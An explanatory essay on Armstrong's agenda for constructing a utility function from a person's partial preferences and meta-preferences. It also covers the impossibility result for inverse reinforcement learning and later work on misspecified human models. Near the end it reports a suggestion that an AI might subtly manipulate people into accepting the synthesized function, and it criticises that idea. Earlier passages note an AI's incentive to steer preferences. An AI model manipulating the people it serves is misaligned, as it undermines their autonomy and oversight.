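# Synthesizing a utility function from partial preferences and meta-preferences

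## Why a person's values would have to be constructed

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of its theory represents what a person wants as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which makes it possible to rank outcomes and compare risky choices by their expected value. People have many small judgments, many of which conflict, and opinions about which judgments should count, but nobody has a finished rule of this kind. Some researchers therefore propose building a utility function from these judgments and opinions, though others doubt that a utility function is the right thing to build. The best-known proposal is a June 2019 research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

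A smoker may prefer coffee with a cigarette to the same coffee without one, and also prefer healthy lungs at sixty to damaged ones. Each of these is a partial preference, a comparison a person makes inside a mental model between situations that differ in only one respect. She may also want the craving to have less influence over what she does. That is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. Each preference has a weight, a number for how strongly she holds it.

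In an invented example, the smoker's craving has weight 3, her health has weight 2, and smoking is certain to ruin her health. A utility function that just adds up the weights gives smoking 3 and quitting 2, so it ranks smoking higher. If the meta-preference halves the weight of the craving, smoking drops to 1.5 and quitting ranks higher. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, smoking scores 2.7 and still ranks higher. There may be no fact in the smoker's mind that determines whether the right cut is a half or a tenth, so somebody has to choose a procedure. Armstrong calls this procedure synthesis, and the resulting utility function is constructed rather than discovered in the sense that it depends partly on that choice.

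### Reading values off behavior

Inferring a person's values from her behavior seems simpler than constructing them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's objective from its actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it has helped to predict trajectories and guide self-driving cars, among other uses.

To infer a person's objective from their actions, an observer needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The usual models assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose noisily but favor better options. But people also err systematically. If a smoker who wants to quit lights up at every coffee break, an observer who expects only random errors will eventually conclude that she wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient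 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone cannot separate a person's errors from their wants, so learning both together from the same behavior does not solve the problem.

The setup assumes that the observer already knows how the world works and the person's whole policy (what she would do in every situation), so more observation would add nothing. The observer then has to explain the policy with a pair made up of a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and foolishness. The pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

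Consider a single situation, the coffee break, with two actions, smoking and abstaining. The smoker always smokes. At least four pairs fit:

| Reading of the smoker | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants to smoke | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher score |
| Anti-rational, hates smoking | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower score |
| No goals at all | 0 | 0 | Returns "smoke" whatever the scores are |
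| Wants to quit, gives in to craving | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher score unless a craving strikes, as it does at every coffee break |

The same trick works for any policy, however complicated. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces her behavior exactly. So does a planner that picks the lowest, if the signs of the rewards are reversed. A planner that always outputs her policy, whatever reward it is given, is compatible with every reward. This last fact alone proves Armstrong and Mindermann's opening theorem, that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

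Researchers already knew of some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, for example, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can clear up much of the remaining ambiguity. Irrationality adds an ambiguity that more environments might not remove, and it could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an AI does without knowing the true reward, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

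The ambiguity also extends to manipulation. A person's policy covers what she does after watching a manipulative cigarette advertisement, or after somebody drugs her. One planner-reward pair that fits her policy treats her as perfectly rational throughout, with wants that favor the brand once she has seen the advertisement. Another keeps her wants the same and attributes the change to interference with her planner. An AI that could influence her would have reason to prefer the first account, and her behavior would not contradict it.

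### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and the usual way to choose among them is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

Suppose we have the simplest pair that fits the smoker. Running its planner on its reward yields her policy, so adding an instruction or so to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions give a program for the goalless pair, in which the planner ignores its input and always returns that policy, and the reward scores everything zero. The goalless pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair. The same holds for the pair in which she wants exactly whatever she does, and for the pair in which she wants to avoid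 whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Every pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R) that produces identical behavior and takes almost no extra code, so a preference for simplicity barely separates a person's reward from its exact opposite.

This holds for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The argument fails for a language designed to encode the right answer as a single symbol, but designing one requires already knowing the right answer. By their analysis, the razor still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if the planner and reward must be about equally complex, because one can split the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

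Their argument also requires that the pair most people would recognize, in which the smoker wants to quit but gives in, be more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with arguments and a conjecture, but no proof. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, a bias known as anchoring. A pair that treats this as a bias must specify the size of the effect for each kind of good, including that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Judgments about what counts as an error also vary between cultures and individuals, and people change their own when someone argues with them, so it is hard to see how a short program could extract these judgments from the policy.

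This is the weakest part of the case. A pair can be very complex and still be the shortest route to a complex policy. If brains do compute wants and plans separately, the shortest program for the behavior may well contain the sensible pair. The same style of argument would also count against physics, since one can always replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists every event. The objection seems right, but it leaves the conjecture open rather than refuting it. It is much weaker against the sign flip. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its sign-flipped version is only slightly longer, by an amount that depends on the programming language, so an AI relying on simplicity would have only a small margin against choosing the opposite of what the person wants.

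### What a normative assumption adds

Yet people routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and could not be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between two planner-reward pairs generating the same policy. One of his examples is the assumption that stated regret is accurate.

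Suppose the smoker says she wishes she hadn't lit her cigarette. Without the assumption about regret, her statement is just more behavior, and every reading in the table can be adjusted to fit it (for example, the goalless planner now returns "smoke, then complain"). With the assumption, her statement is evidence about her reward, and it rules out both the rational smoker and the goalless one. It doesn't rule out the anti-rational smoker, because someone who does what she hates would also have reason to regret it. Ruling her out requires a further assumption, for instance that people mostly get themselves what they want when nothing tempts them. Armstrong also points out that people lie and mislead, so the assumption about regret needs qualifying before anyone builds it into a machine.

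No observation could confirm such an assumption, because the pairs it separates predict the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's point that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without adding a premise.

### What later work found

The impossibility result has held up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses it to argue that people's biases can't be learned alongside their preferences without some constraint on the errors people make, because otherwise nothing rules out that they are minimizing their own satisfaction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes it to mean that a method must either assume a behavioral model or learn one from data, and proposes learning one from examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it. This works around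 the theorem by moving the normative assumption into the training data, because somebody has to supply the rewards.

Most methods still assume a model of how people act on their wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that standard inverse reinforcement learning typically treats all demonstrations as if a single such model had produced them. So it matters a good deal how inaccurate the model can be before the inferred wants are wrong, and later work has made this much clearer.

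Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person took a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumed the person was rational apart from random errors inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the better one. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) adds that people may plan with a simplified picture of their task, in which case the observer has to infer that picture as well as the reward.

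Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford developed the general theory in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that a model of perfect optimality is not robust to any error. By contrast, the noisily rational model still identifies the best course of action as long as the real person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. The smoker who wants to quit fails that condition, because her most frequent action at the coffee break is the wrong one.

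None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor γ by which a person scales down rewards that lie one step further in the future. If a person's reward includes an added bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever she moves from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of situations, the bonuses cancel over time, apart from a fixed term for the starting point, so she behaves exactly as she would without them. If an observer adds up the same bonuses with a slightly different factor γ′, they no longer cancel, and each later situation s that she visits leaves a remainder proportional to (γ − γ′)Φ(s). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh everything else, however close γ and γ′ are. Two rewards that produce identical behavior in her can therefore rank plans quite differently when evaluated with γ′, and an observer who infers a single reward from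 that behavior must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much a mistaken model of a person can distort the reward inferred from her choices. The distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. However small the mistake about her discount rate, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. Small mistakes about how her environment works have the same effect. A wrong guess about how noisy her choices are does no harm.

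These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too can construct tiny biases that ruin the inference, but only by altering the person's choices at exactly the points the observer sees. If the real and the assumed behavior both respond smoothly enough to the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the behavioral model. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play toward the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily.

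The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in Lunar Lander the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate let the reward be anything, though they grant that restricting it may remove some of the problems, provided the restriction still allows the true reward. Hong and colleagues' hopeful result is relevant to an engineer who knows roughly what a person wants and lacks only a number or two. It gives little reason to think that anyone could learn all of a person's values by watching them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect anyone to fully remove either the ambiguity or the modeling error, except possibly in very narrow domains.

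### Looking inside the agent

An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper hints at where else to look. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money and, having worked out the odds from the cards, expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win big and, judging from his manner, expects to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action.

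Suppose we could read the procedure that Alice runs. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. We could tell the two versions apart by reading the procedure, though not from her action alone. But we would need to know that the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

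In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong says the theorem clashes with common sense because its mathematics doesn't tie "values" to anything observable in the real world. He concluded that a definition of preference has to rest on something other than behavior. He chose the comparisons people make inside their mental models, while accepting that this choice is itself a normative assumption. His 2019 agenda proposes to collect those comparisons, adjust their weights according to the person's meta-preferences, and combine them into one utility function.

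## Armstrong's 2019 agenda, step by step

Armstrong labeled the agenda version 0.9 because he wanted criticism before he called it finished. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that people have stronger opinions about how to combine a person's comparisons than about how to find them, because they can see how the comparisons might fit together and would like to combine them differently. He thinks finding them matters more, because that determines what there is to combine. Even so, the agenda describes how to combine comparisons in far more detail and leaves much of the work of finding them to future neuroscience and machine learning.

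### What a partial preference is

The formal definition comes from one of his earlier posts, *One-step hypothetical preferences*, which uses gossip as its example. Someone is thinking about which of four friends are sleeping together. Her mental model contains six yes-or-no variables, one for each possible pair. It also contains twelve variables for what the friends believe, two for each pair. These record whether each of the other two friends thinks the pair is together, thinks it isn't, or doesn't know.

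A set of states fixes some of the variables and leaves the others open. Take the rumor that X is sleeping with Y, while A believes that X and Y are not involved and that Y is sleeping with Z, which is false. This fixes four of the eighteen variables. A grounding function then connects each set of states to the real worlds that it is about. (How to find that function is a hard problem in its own right.)

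The last ingredient is a judgment function J, which takes two sets of states and returns a number. J(S, T) is positive if the person thinks S is better than T and negative if she thinks S is worse. Swapping the two flips the sign, so J(T, S) = −J(S, T). The size of the number is the weight of the preference. Let S be the rumor, and let T be the same affair with A knowing the truth. Someone who hates to see a friend deceived has a negative J(S, T), perhaps −2 if it bothers her a little and −10 if she can't stand it. J is undefined for almost every other pair, because she has never compared them. Armstrong admits that weight is difficult to define, but the later steps need only relative weights.

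He revised this definition more than once. *Partial preferences and models* built each possible world from two components, in a version he later marked obsolete. The newer *Toy model piece #4* uses a one-to-one function. A reader pointed out that "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches" is awkward to express that way, since each apple would need two inferior counterparts.

Another reader raised a more basic worry about the sign rule. Someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule. Armstrong replied that the preference is conditional on a variable in the person's model that the description left out, such as what they have eaten lately. Including that variable removes the contradiction. The reader accepted this but worried that if people overlook a variable in a case as easy as apples and oranges, an AI built on the formalism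 may overlook variables that matter much more. The worry seems fair, because the definition takes a person's model as given and doesn't specify which variables it contains.

### Short questions

At any moment, a person has very few comparisons in mind. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about her politics or her taste in music, though she could immediately tell a friend about either. Armstrong credits the researcher Wei Dai with a similar point about translators, who have a great deal of knowledge that they can't reach by introspection and can use only when they have sentences to translate.

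Armstrong therefore defines a person's preferences partly by what she would think if something prompted her. He uses "hypothetical" to mean any brief event that makes her call up a mental model and make a judgment within it, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. She only needs to think, not answer. He takes a short period, such as a week, and considers every brief event that could happen first in it. All the models and judgments that these events would trigger define her preferences at that time.

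Only one event can come first in an actual week, so nobody could gather the collection by asking. Armstrong intends it as a target for an AI to estimate from other evidence, such as what she says in situations where people have little reason to lie.

Armstrong keeps the events brief for two reasons. First, human values are easy to influence. A question can push a person's thinking in one direction or even create a new preference, and long interactions can create extreme preferences. Second, the questioner may have a stake in the answers. An AI that will later pursue the utility function it is now estimating could benefit from steering people toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong mentions separate work on removing that incentive, but he doesn't rely on it alone.

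A brief question can raise an issue that someone has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. Her first reaction is informative. Armstrong calls such questions one-step hypotheticals. He compares them to a first, tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But Armstrong asks only what the person as she is now would think on first meeting the issue.

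A reader asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to invent some. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to conflict more often than answers to familiar questions do, and to vary with phrasing and timing, but not to be random. How the answers depend on phrasing is also evidence.

People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who wants apples now, will want oranges tomorrow, and mistakenly believes today that she will want apples tomorrow. If asked now, she would give the wrong answer about tomorrow. The post presents this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time, which is in some tension with a definition that depends on one short period.

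Some questions set off a long chain of thought. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. One person answers immediately that no object with merely sentimental value is worth a life. That is a simple partial preference, with one model and one comparison. Armstrong gave a longer answer. He doubted that the relic was genuine but valued it as a medieval object. He reminded himself that he doesn't miss treasures lost long ago, took account of the millions who might enjoy this one, and converted the risk into one expected death. He also considered that firefighters accept danger and are probably young. He finally decided against the rescue.

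Armstrong calls a verdict composite when a person reaches it by stringing together several small judgments. The verdict isn't a partial preference, because it doesn't exist in any single mental model. The procedure should collect the small judgments and treat the way the person strung them together as a meta-preference about what to consider and what to ignore.

Conditional preferences need similar care. A person may sincerely think, "If I hear a convincing argument that X is good, I want to prefer X." If the procedure accepted that preference as stated, a persuasive AI could talk her into anything, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the questions brief. Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate her, is enough to meet the condition.

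### Less weight for extreme situations

Armstrong gives less weight to answers about very strange things, such as heaven and hell or conscious plants, even when the questions are brief. People have no experience of these situations, and the concepts they use to judge them may not apply. For example, a conscious plant may not be a plant in the current sense of the word.

The person may feel completely certain about hell. The discount comes from the designers of the procedure, and Armstrong stresses that we should keep their assumptions separate from hers. He also suggests a small penalty on ambiguous extreme situations themselves, to give the AI a slight reason to avoid them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he explained that strangeness has little to do with technology. The world of *Star Trek* counts as ordinary because its characters make choices that we understand. A species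 bred to want slavery without enjoying it would count as strange. Our intuitions about this species conflict because we object to slavery on the assumption that it is coerced, and we expect people mostly to enjoy what they want.

Sometimes a concept stops making sense but the preference behind it still applies. For example, a person who prefers "natural" products often assumes that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong proposes to extract those associations, because they still make sense in a world where "natural" no longer does.

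### Sorting, extending and adding

The agenda sorts preferences into six types and handles each type differently.

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | Wanting somebody to understand black holes | Add by weight |
| About one's identity | Wanting to understand black holes oneself | Combine so that none suffers too much |
| About one's other preferences | Wanting a craving to count for less | Raise or lower weights |
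| About the synthesis | Wanting simple preferences to count for more | Change how the lower levels combine |
| Self-referring | Wanting less weight for all simple meta-preferences, this one included | Unsolved |
| About the result as a whole | Dreading a future that only looks attractive | Use for checks from outside |

Most of the work concerns preferences about the world. Someone who avoids an alley for fear of muggers has made a comparison about one alley on one night. A utility function could agree with every such comparison and be useless everywhere else. Armstrong therefore groups similar preferences and extends each group to every possible world. He might group the fear of muggers with other fears as a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. The extended preference applies to every world, but in only one respect, so it has no bearing on, say, whether a world contains good music.

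Grouping the preferences requires a standard of similarity. Ordinary clustering algorithms could supply one, but the person's own meta-preferences might do better. If she strongly wants to be free of bias, she has some notion of what bias is, and the procedure could use that notion to separate her biased preferences from the others. Within each group, a learning algorithm then fits a score for every world to the weighted comparisons, which are noisy, so it has to tolerate some disagreement. Armstrong likens this to Jacob Falkovich's use of a spreadsheet to look for a life partner. Falkovich split the goal into subgoals, compared candidates two at a time on each, and turned the comparisons into scores. In Armstrong's version, machine learning also has to find the subgoals.

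One commenter thought the agenda had skipped the real difficulty here. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and didn't see how standard machine learning could. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belongs to the earlier step that establishes what a mental symbol refers to. That is reasonable, but it makes the earlier step much harder, because a grounding good enough for alleys and cinemas wouldn't be good enough for all possible worlds.

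The next step is to put the groups on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add them up. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions. He imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies, who might combine charity work with aggressive online games. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that charity work alone scores 1 for altruism and 0 for aggression, that murder scores 0 and 1, and that charity work plus the games scores 0.9 and 0.7. With equal weights, either extreme totals 1 and the compromise totals 1.6, so the compromise wins. If the best compromise scored only 0.4 on both, it would total 0.8, and an extreme would win, completely sacrificing one of the preferences. Armstrong expects people's preferences to be that opposed only very rarely.

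The synthesized utility function ranks states of the world and of the person, including their histories, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead. Armstrong chose a utility function mainly because he expects other kinds of goals to drift over time.

### Preferences about who one is

Armstrong is less willing to take that bet with identity preferences, which he considers more fragile. Someone who wants to be both generous and well read doesn't want to become a saint who never opens a book. Suppose the saint's life scores 1 for generosity and 0 for reading, and a mixed life scores 0.45 on each. Adding the scores ranks the saint's life higher, by 1 to 0.9. For identity preferences, Armstrong suggests a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the lowest score and so ranks the mixed life higher.

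Armstrong includes preferences about how one achieves things, which he calls gratifications, such as wanting to win a game with a brilliant move rather than just win it. The special treatment is a default, so if the person's own judgments reveal how much of one trait she would trade for another, that exchange rate should be used instead.

### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong next orders the meta-preferences so that each refers only to preferences below it. The procedure first combines the meta-preferences with one another, in the same way as ordinary preferences, and then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below. For example, the smoker wants her craving to count for less. Suppose she also suspects that this wish is her mother's opinion rather than her own, and wants to trust it less. The procedure lowers the weight of the wish before using it to lower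 the weight of the craving.

A meta-preference doesn't automatically override the preferences below it. If someone has a vague desire to live up to a formal standard and a strong love for a particular person, the standard should barely affect the love. Other meta-preferences are strong and common. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the default doesn't favor long-term wishes over short-term ones, so the wish to be thin has no priority over the wish for a slice of cake. But he said many people would want their long-term wishes to have priority, and their meta-preferences would shift the balance.

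People may also have views about the synthesis itself, such as wanting higher-order preferences to count for more or valuing simplicity. Armstrong allows these views to change the procedure but not to dictate its output, so "give simple preferences extra weight" is acceptable but "the final utility function should be simple" isn't. The procedure first combines the highest-level views by the default method, and the result determines how to combine the next level down.

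The default has to be applied first, even for someone who dislikes it, because otherwise the procedure might never finish. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a rule that favors simple wishes would strengthen the wish that produced it. A wish for a complex moral system can be just as simple, and the rule it produces would then weaken it. Starting from a fixed method prevents such loops and guarantees some answer, but it also gives the designers' choice of method some influence on everyone's result.

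In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critic trusts this part of the agenda least. People often make remarks about how to reason over their values that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. The procedure has to rely on such remarks because it gathers isolated answers to brief questions, without building a full model of the person that could make the answers consistent. Armstrong's ordering prevents loops but doesn't correct unwise remarks. The critic concludes that the overall design should change because of this practical weakness in what people can report.

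### The outside check

Summing a person's preferences already gives some protection against disaster. Bad extrapolation might make preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth add up to a reason to kill everyone, but nearly everyone also has a strong preference against killing everyone, which counts against that outcome in the sum.

Armstrong doesn't think this is enough, because some fears are hard to express as comparisons inside a small mental model. One is the fear of a "siren world," a future that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible. He would keep a few such considerations outside the procedure and use them to judge the finished function. A person could apply them, or an AI could while it does the synthesis. He also wants to run experiments in complicated toy environments to check whether the procedure behaves as its designers expect.

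Armstrong argues that a function defined as the synthesis of what a person wants could still be a disaster, because the formalism doesn't capture everything she wants. He concedes that the outside criteria are then partly the designers' own, and that the designers will sometimes override the person, if only because most people have never thought about how to synthesize preferences.

Armstrong also described a test for the procedure to the Future of Life Institute. Many of the procedure's details are arbitrary, so reasonable variations should all give acceptable results. Consider someone torn between maximizing total happiness and maximizing average happiness. A powerful AI might create very different futures depending on whether it weighted the two theories 50–50 or 45–55. Since she hardly knows which mix is hers, neither future should be a catastrophe if the other is fine. Armstrong says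 the whole approach has gone wrong if a small change in the method would produce a disaster. This is a good test, but it can't be run on paper.

### Limits that Armstrong sets

The function describes one person around one moment. Armstrong would allow an average over a longer period, which would smooth out passing urges but leave more time for manipulation or drift.

If a person is bigoted or selfish, her synthesized utility function will reflect that. The procedure does correct factual mistakes, however. If she wants to date somebody because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the procedure keeps her desires for happiness and respect, and an AI following the result would steer her away from the date.

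Armstrong deliberately avoids idealization. In the interview he retold his story about a man who wants to be more compassionate. The man comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes humanity because it damages mountains. Each step satisfied the person he was when he took it, but nothing tied the later steps to what compassion meant at the start. Armstrong prefers a messy synthesis that stays near the person's starting point to an elegant one that might end up far from it.

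This leaves little room for moral growth, which many people want. Someone can still learn facts, which sometimes feels like moral learning. The procedure could schedule her to become a little less selfish each year, but Armstrong considers that a cheat because it would already have settled who she would become. He told the Future of Life Institute that this was one of his two greatest conceptual worries.

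He also leaves out how to combine different people's utility functions. *Combining individual preference utility functions* notes that the obvious method is to weight each function by some measure of intensity and add them together. But many people have preferences about how others should live, and some want others to suffer. Armstrong would disregard a wish to lower someone into boiling acid, but not the pleasure of beating someone at chess, and he isn't sure where to draw the line.

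### People who reject the result

Armstrong's other major worry is self-reference. A meta-preference such as "penalize all simple meta-preferences" is itself simple, so it applies to itself. If the procedure follows this meta-preference, it must give it less weight, and then has less reason to follow it. Armstrong thinks existing ideas from logic can probably solve the formal paradoxes of this kind.

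Armstrong is more concerned that most people dislike having values imposed on them. If a machine tells them what they really want, many will reject its answer, whatever it is. In effect, they prefer to reject any synthesized utility function, and no synthesis can satisfy that preference. Armstrong expects people in general to reject the AI's version or want to change it, and he considers this a perfectly good preference to have. He counts it as a kind of gratification, since people object more to how they got the result than to what it contains.

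Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the function, with the AI proposing a first version and refining it through conversation. He also suggests that, if we were confident that the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong replied that people would otherwise insist on a slightly different function simply because a machine had proposed this one. Another reader responded that it would be better to let people rebel and change the function, because anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI even less.

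The second reader has the stronger argument. The agenda is carefully designed to prevent an AI from shaping the preferences it is measuring, but this suggestion would let the AI shape them at the end. It would also require someone to know that the function was safe before the person it describes had agreed to it.

### Would a rough version be good enough?

The full utility function depends on millions of comparisons that nobody has made, so a real AI could compute only a rough version. Armstrong grants that the rough version would probably differ a lot from the full one by most formal measures, but he argues that it would still avoid catastrophe. Suppose an AI considers ending all meaningful human contact, because contact sometimes hurts and people dislike pain. Most people's preferences would condemn a world of total loneliness, and this would be at least as clear to a very intelligent AI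 as it is to us, so the AI wouldn't do it. Armstrong finds it hard to think of a failure that people would recognize immediately and a smart AI would miss.

A commenter asked how the AI's intelligence could matter here. As the commenter understood the plan, people would build the synthesis procedure separately and give its output to the AI. Then the AI might see that everyone would hate the lonely world and still create it, because its utility function ranked that world highest. Armstrong explained that he had meant an AI that approximates the ideal procedure. This AI would use its intelligence to work out what the ideal procedure would output, and aim at that.

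The commenter agreed that the argument then works, provided the ideal procedure is a good definition of what people want, but asked how anyone would give an AI that goal and why the definition should be trusted. Armstrong answered that one would give the AI a grounding for the symbols, the definition, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. He said that much of the agenda was an argument for the definition, and that both questions needed more research.

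The exchange narrows the claim considerably. If engineers run the procedure once and install the result, the AI's understanding offers no protection. A rough function could match the ideal one on nearly every possible world and still score a terrible world highest, and an AI maximizing the score will find that world. If the AI aims at the ideal procedure instead, its intelligence helps, but someone must first specify the procedure precisely enough to serve as a goal, which nobody had done.

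Even in this second design, the argument covers only failures that people would clearly recognize. It offers much less reassurance about strange futures, where Armstrong says people have no settled preferences. He hopes uncertainty will make an AI careful there. If it knows that we would hate to lose something important but can't tell what, it has a reason to preserve anything that might be valuable. Armstrong acknowledges an ongoing dispute about whether an AI that accounts for its uncertainty can safely maximize an approximation.

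### How likely it is to work

The critic who distrusts the meta-preferences also doubts the general approach, citing what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson. For years, researchers tried to make computers recognize images with hand-designed features and human-style reasoning, but much larger models with far more computing power and almost no hand design finally succeeded. Armstrong's agenda contains many hand-designed parts, and big models might solve some of its problems better without them. The critic compares the agenda to a dam blueprint by someone who hasn't yet studied water and steel.

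Armstrong replied in the Future of Life Institute interview that the lesson applies where we can check the outcome. A programmer can discover that a hand-tuned rule for classifying images was a mistake because the labels can be checked. We can't check a person's values this way, even with more data. His rules are meant to exclude disasters, such as extreme oversimplification, that the data can't rule out, which agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. His reply justifies having some rules but doesn't show that these are the right ones, and it does little to answer the complaint that most of the difficulty lies in getting the comparisons out of people's heads.

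When he published the agenda, Armstrong estimated a somewhat over 10% chance that it would lead to a safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other approaches. The second outcome is modest, since one such idea would be enough. He believed the plan had many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual ones. He warned, however, that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who expected to make great progress on AI in one summer, could have said the same about their plan.

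After working through an example in *Full toy model for preference learning* in October 2019, Armstrong suspected that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the agenda. He returned to the subject in April 2021 with *A possible preference algorithm*. By the time of his 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how an AI should extend its concepts to situations where they no longer clearly apply. That problem had come up in the agenda with conscious plants and "natural" products, and he had handled it mostly by giving such cases less weight.

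## Working out what a mental symbol refers to

Suppose a scanner found the preference "I wish I was rich" in a woman's brain, as a pattern of activity in which one value of an inner variable scores higher than another. A machine could record the preference's direction and weight, but these would not be enough to decide whether to raise her salary, buy her a bigger house or make her neighbors envy her. The machine would also have to work out that "I" refers to her and that "I wish" marks an imagined situation rather than a report on her finances. The preference gives the machine no usable goal until its symbols are connected to things in the world.

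Symbol grounding means working out which feature of the world a mental symbol refers to. Philosophers have long argued about how symbols can have meaning at all. Armstrong wants only enough grounding to define a person's partial preferences, and he treats this as a practical problem that observation can settle, at least in part.

### Testing a symbol by prediction

By Armstrong's definition, an inner variable X is a symbol for an outer variable x, within a set of situations E, if knowing X lets one predict x well in those situations. One way to measure this is mutual information, the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about x:

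I(X, x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

H(x) is the uncertainty about x before learning X, in bits, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty after. In one of his examples, x is whether anyone has broken into a greenhouse, and X is an alarm that rings when the door opens. To use invented numbers, suppose an intruder comes on half of all nights. If every intruder uses the door and nobody else does, the alarm removes the full one bit of uncertainty. If half the intruders climb through a window instead, there is still a one-in-three chance that somebody is inside when the alarm doesn't ring, and the mutual information drops to about 0.31 bits.

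How well the alarm works as a symbol for an intruder depends on the situation. Armstrong thinks arguments about understanding are often about the range of situations in which a symbol works. The computer scientist John McCarthy maintained that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, and the philosopher John Searle denied it. Armstrong sides with Searle, because the thermostat's inner variable (the current in a wire from a thermometer) stops matching the temperature in unusual conditions. He compares the thermostat with a person who is determined to report the temperature correctly and can use thermometers, and with an imaginary superintelligent robot that has the same goal.

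| Situations | Thermostat | Careful person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | Matches the temperature | Matches | Matches |
| Ordinary life | Fails if the thermometer sits in the sun or somebody swaps the wire | Matches | Matches more precisely |
| A rather dumb trickster interferes | Fails | Mostly matches | Matches |
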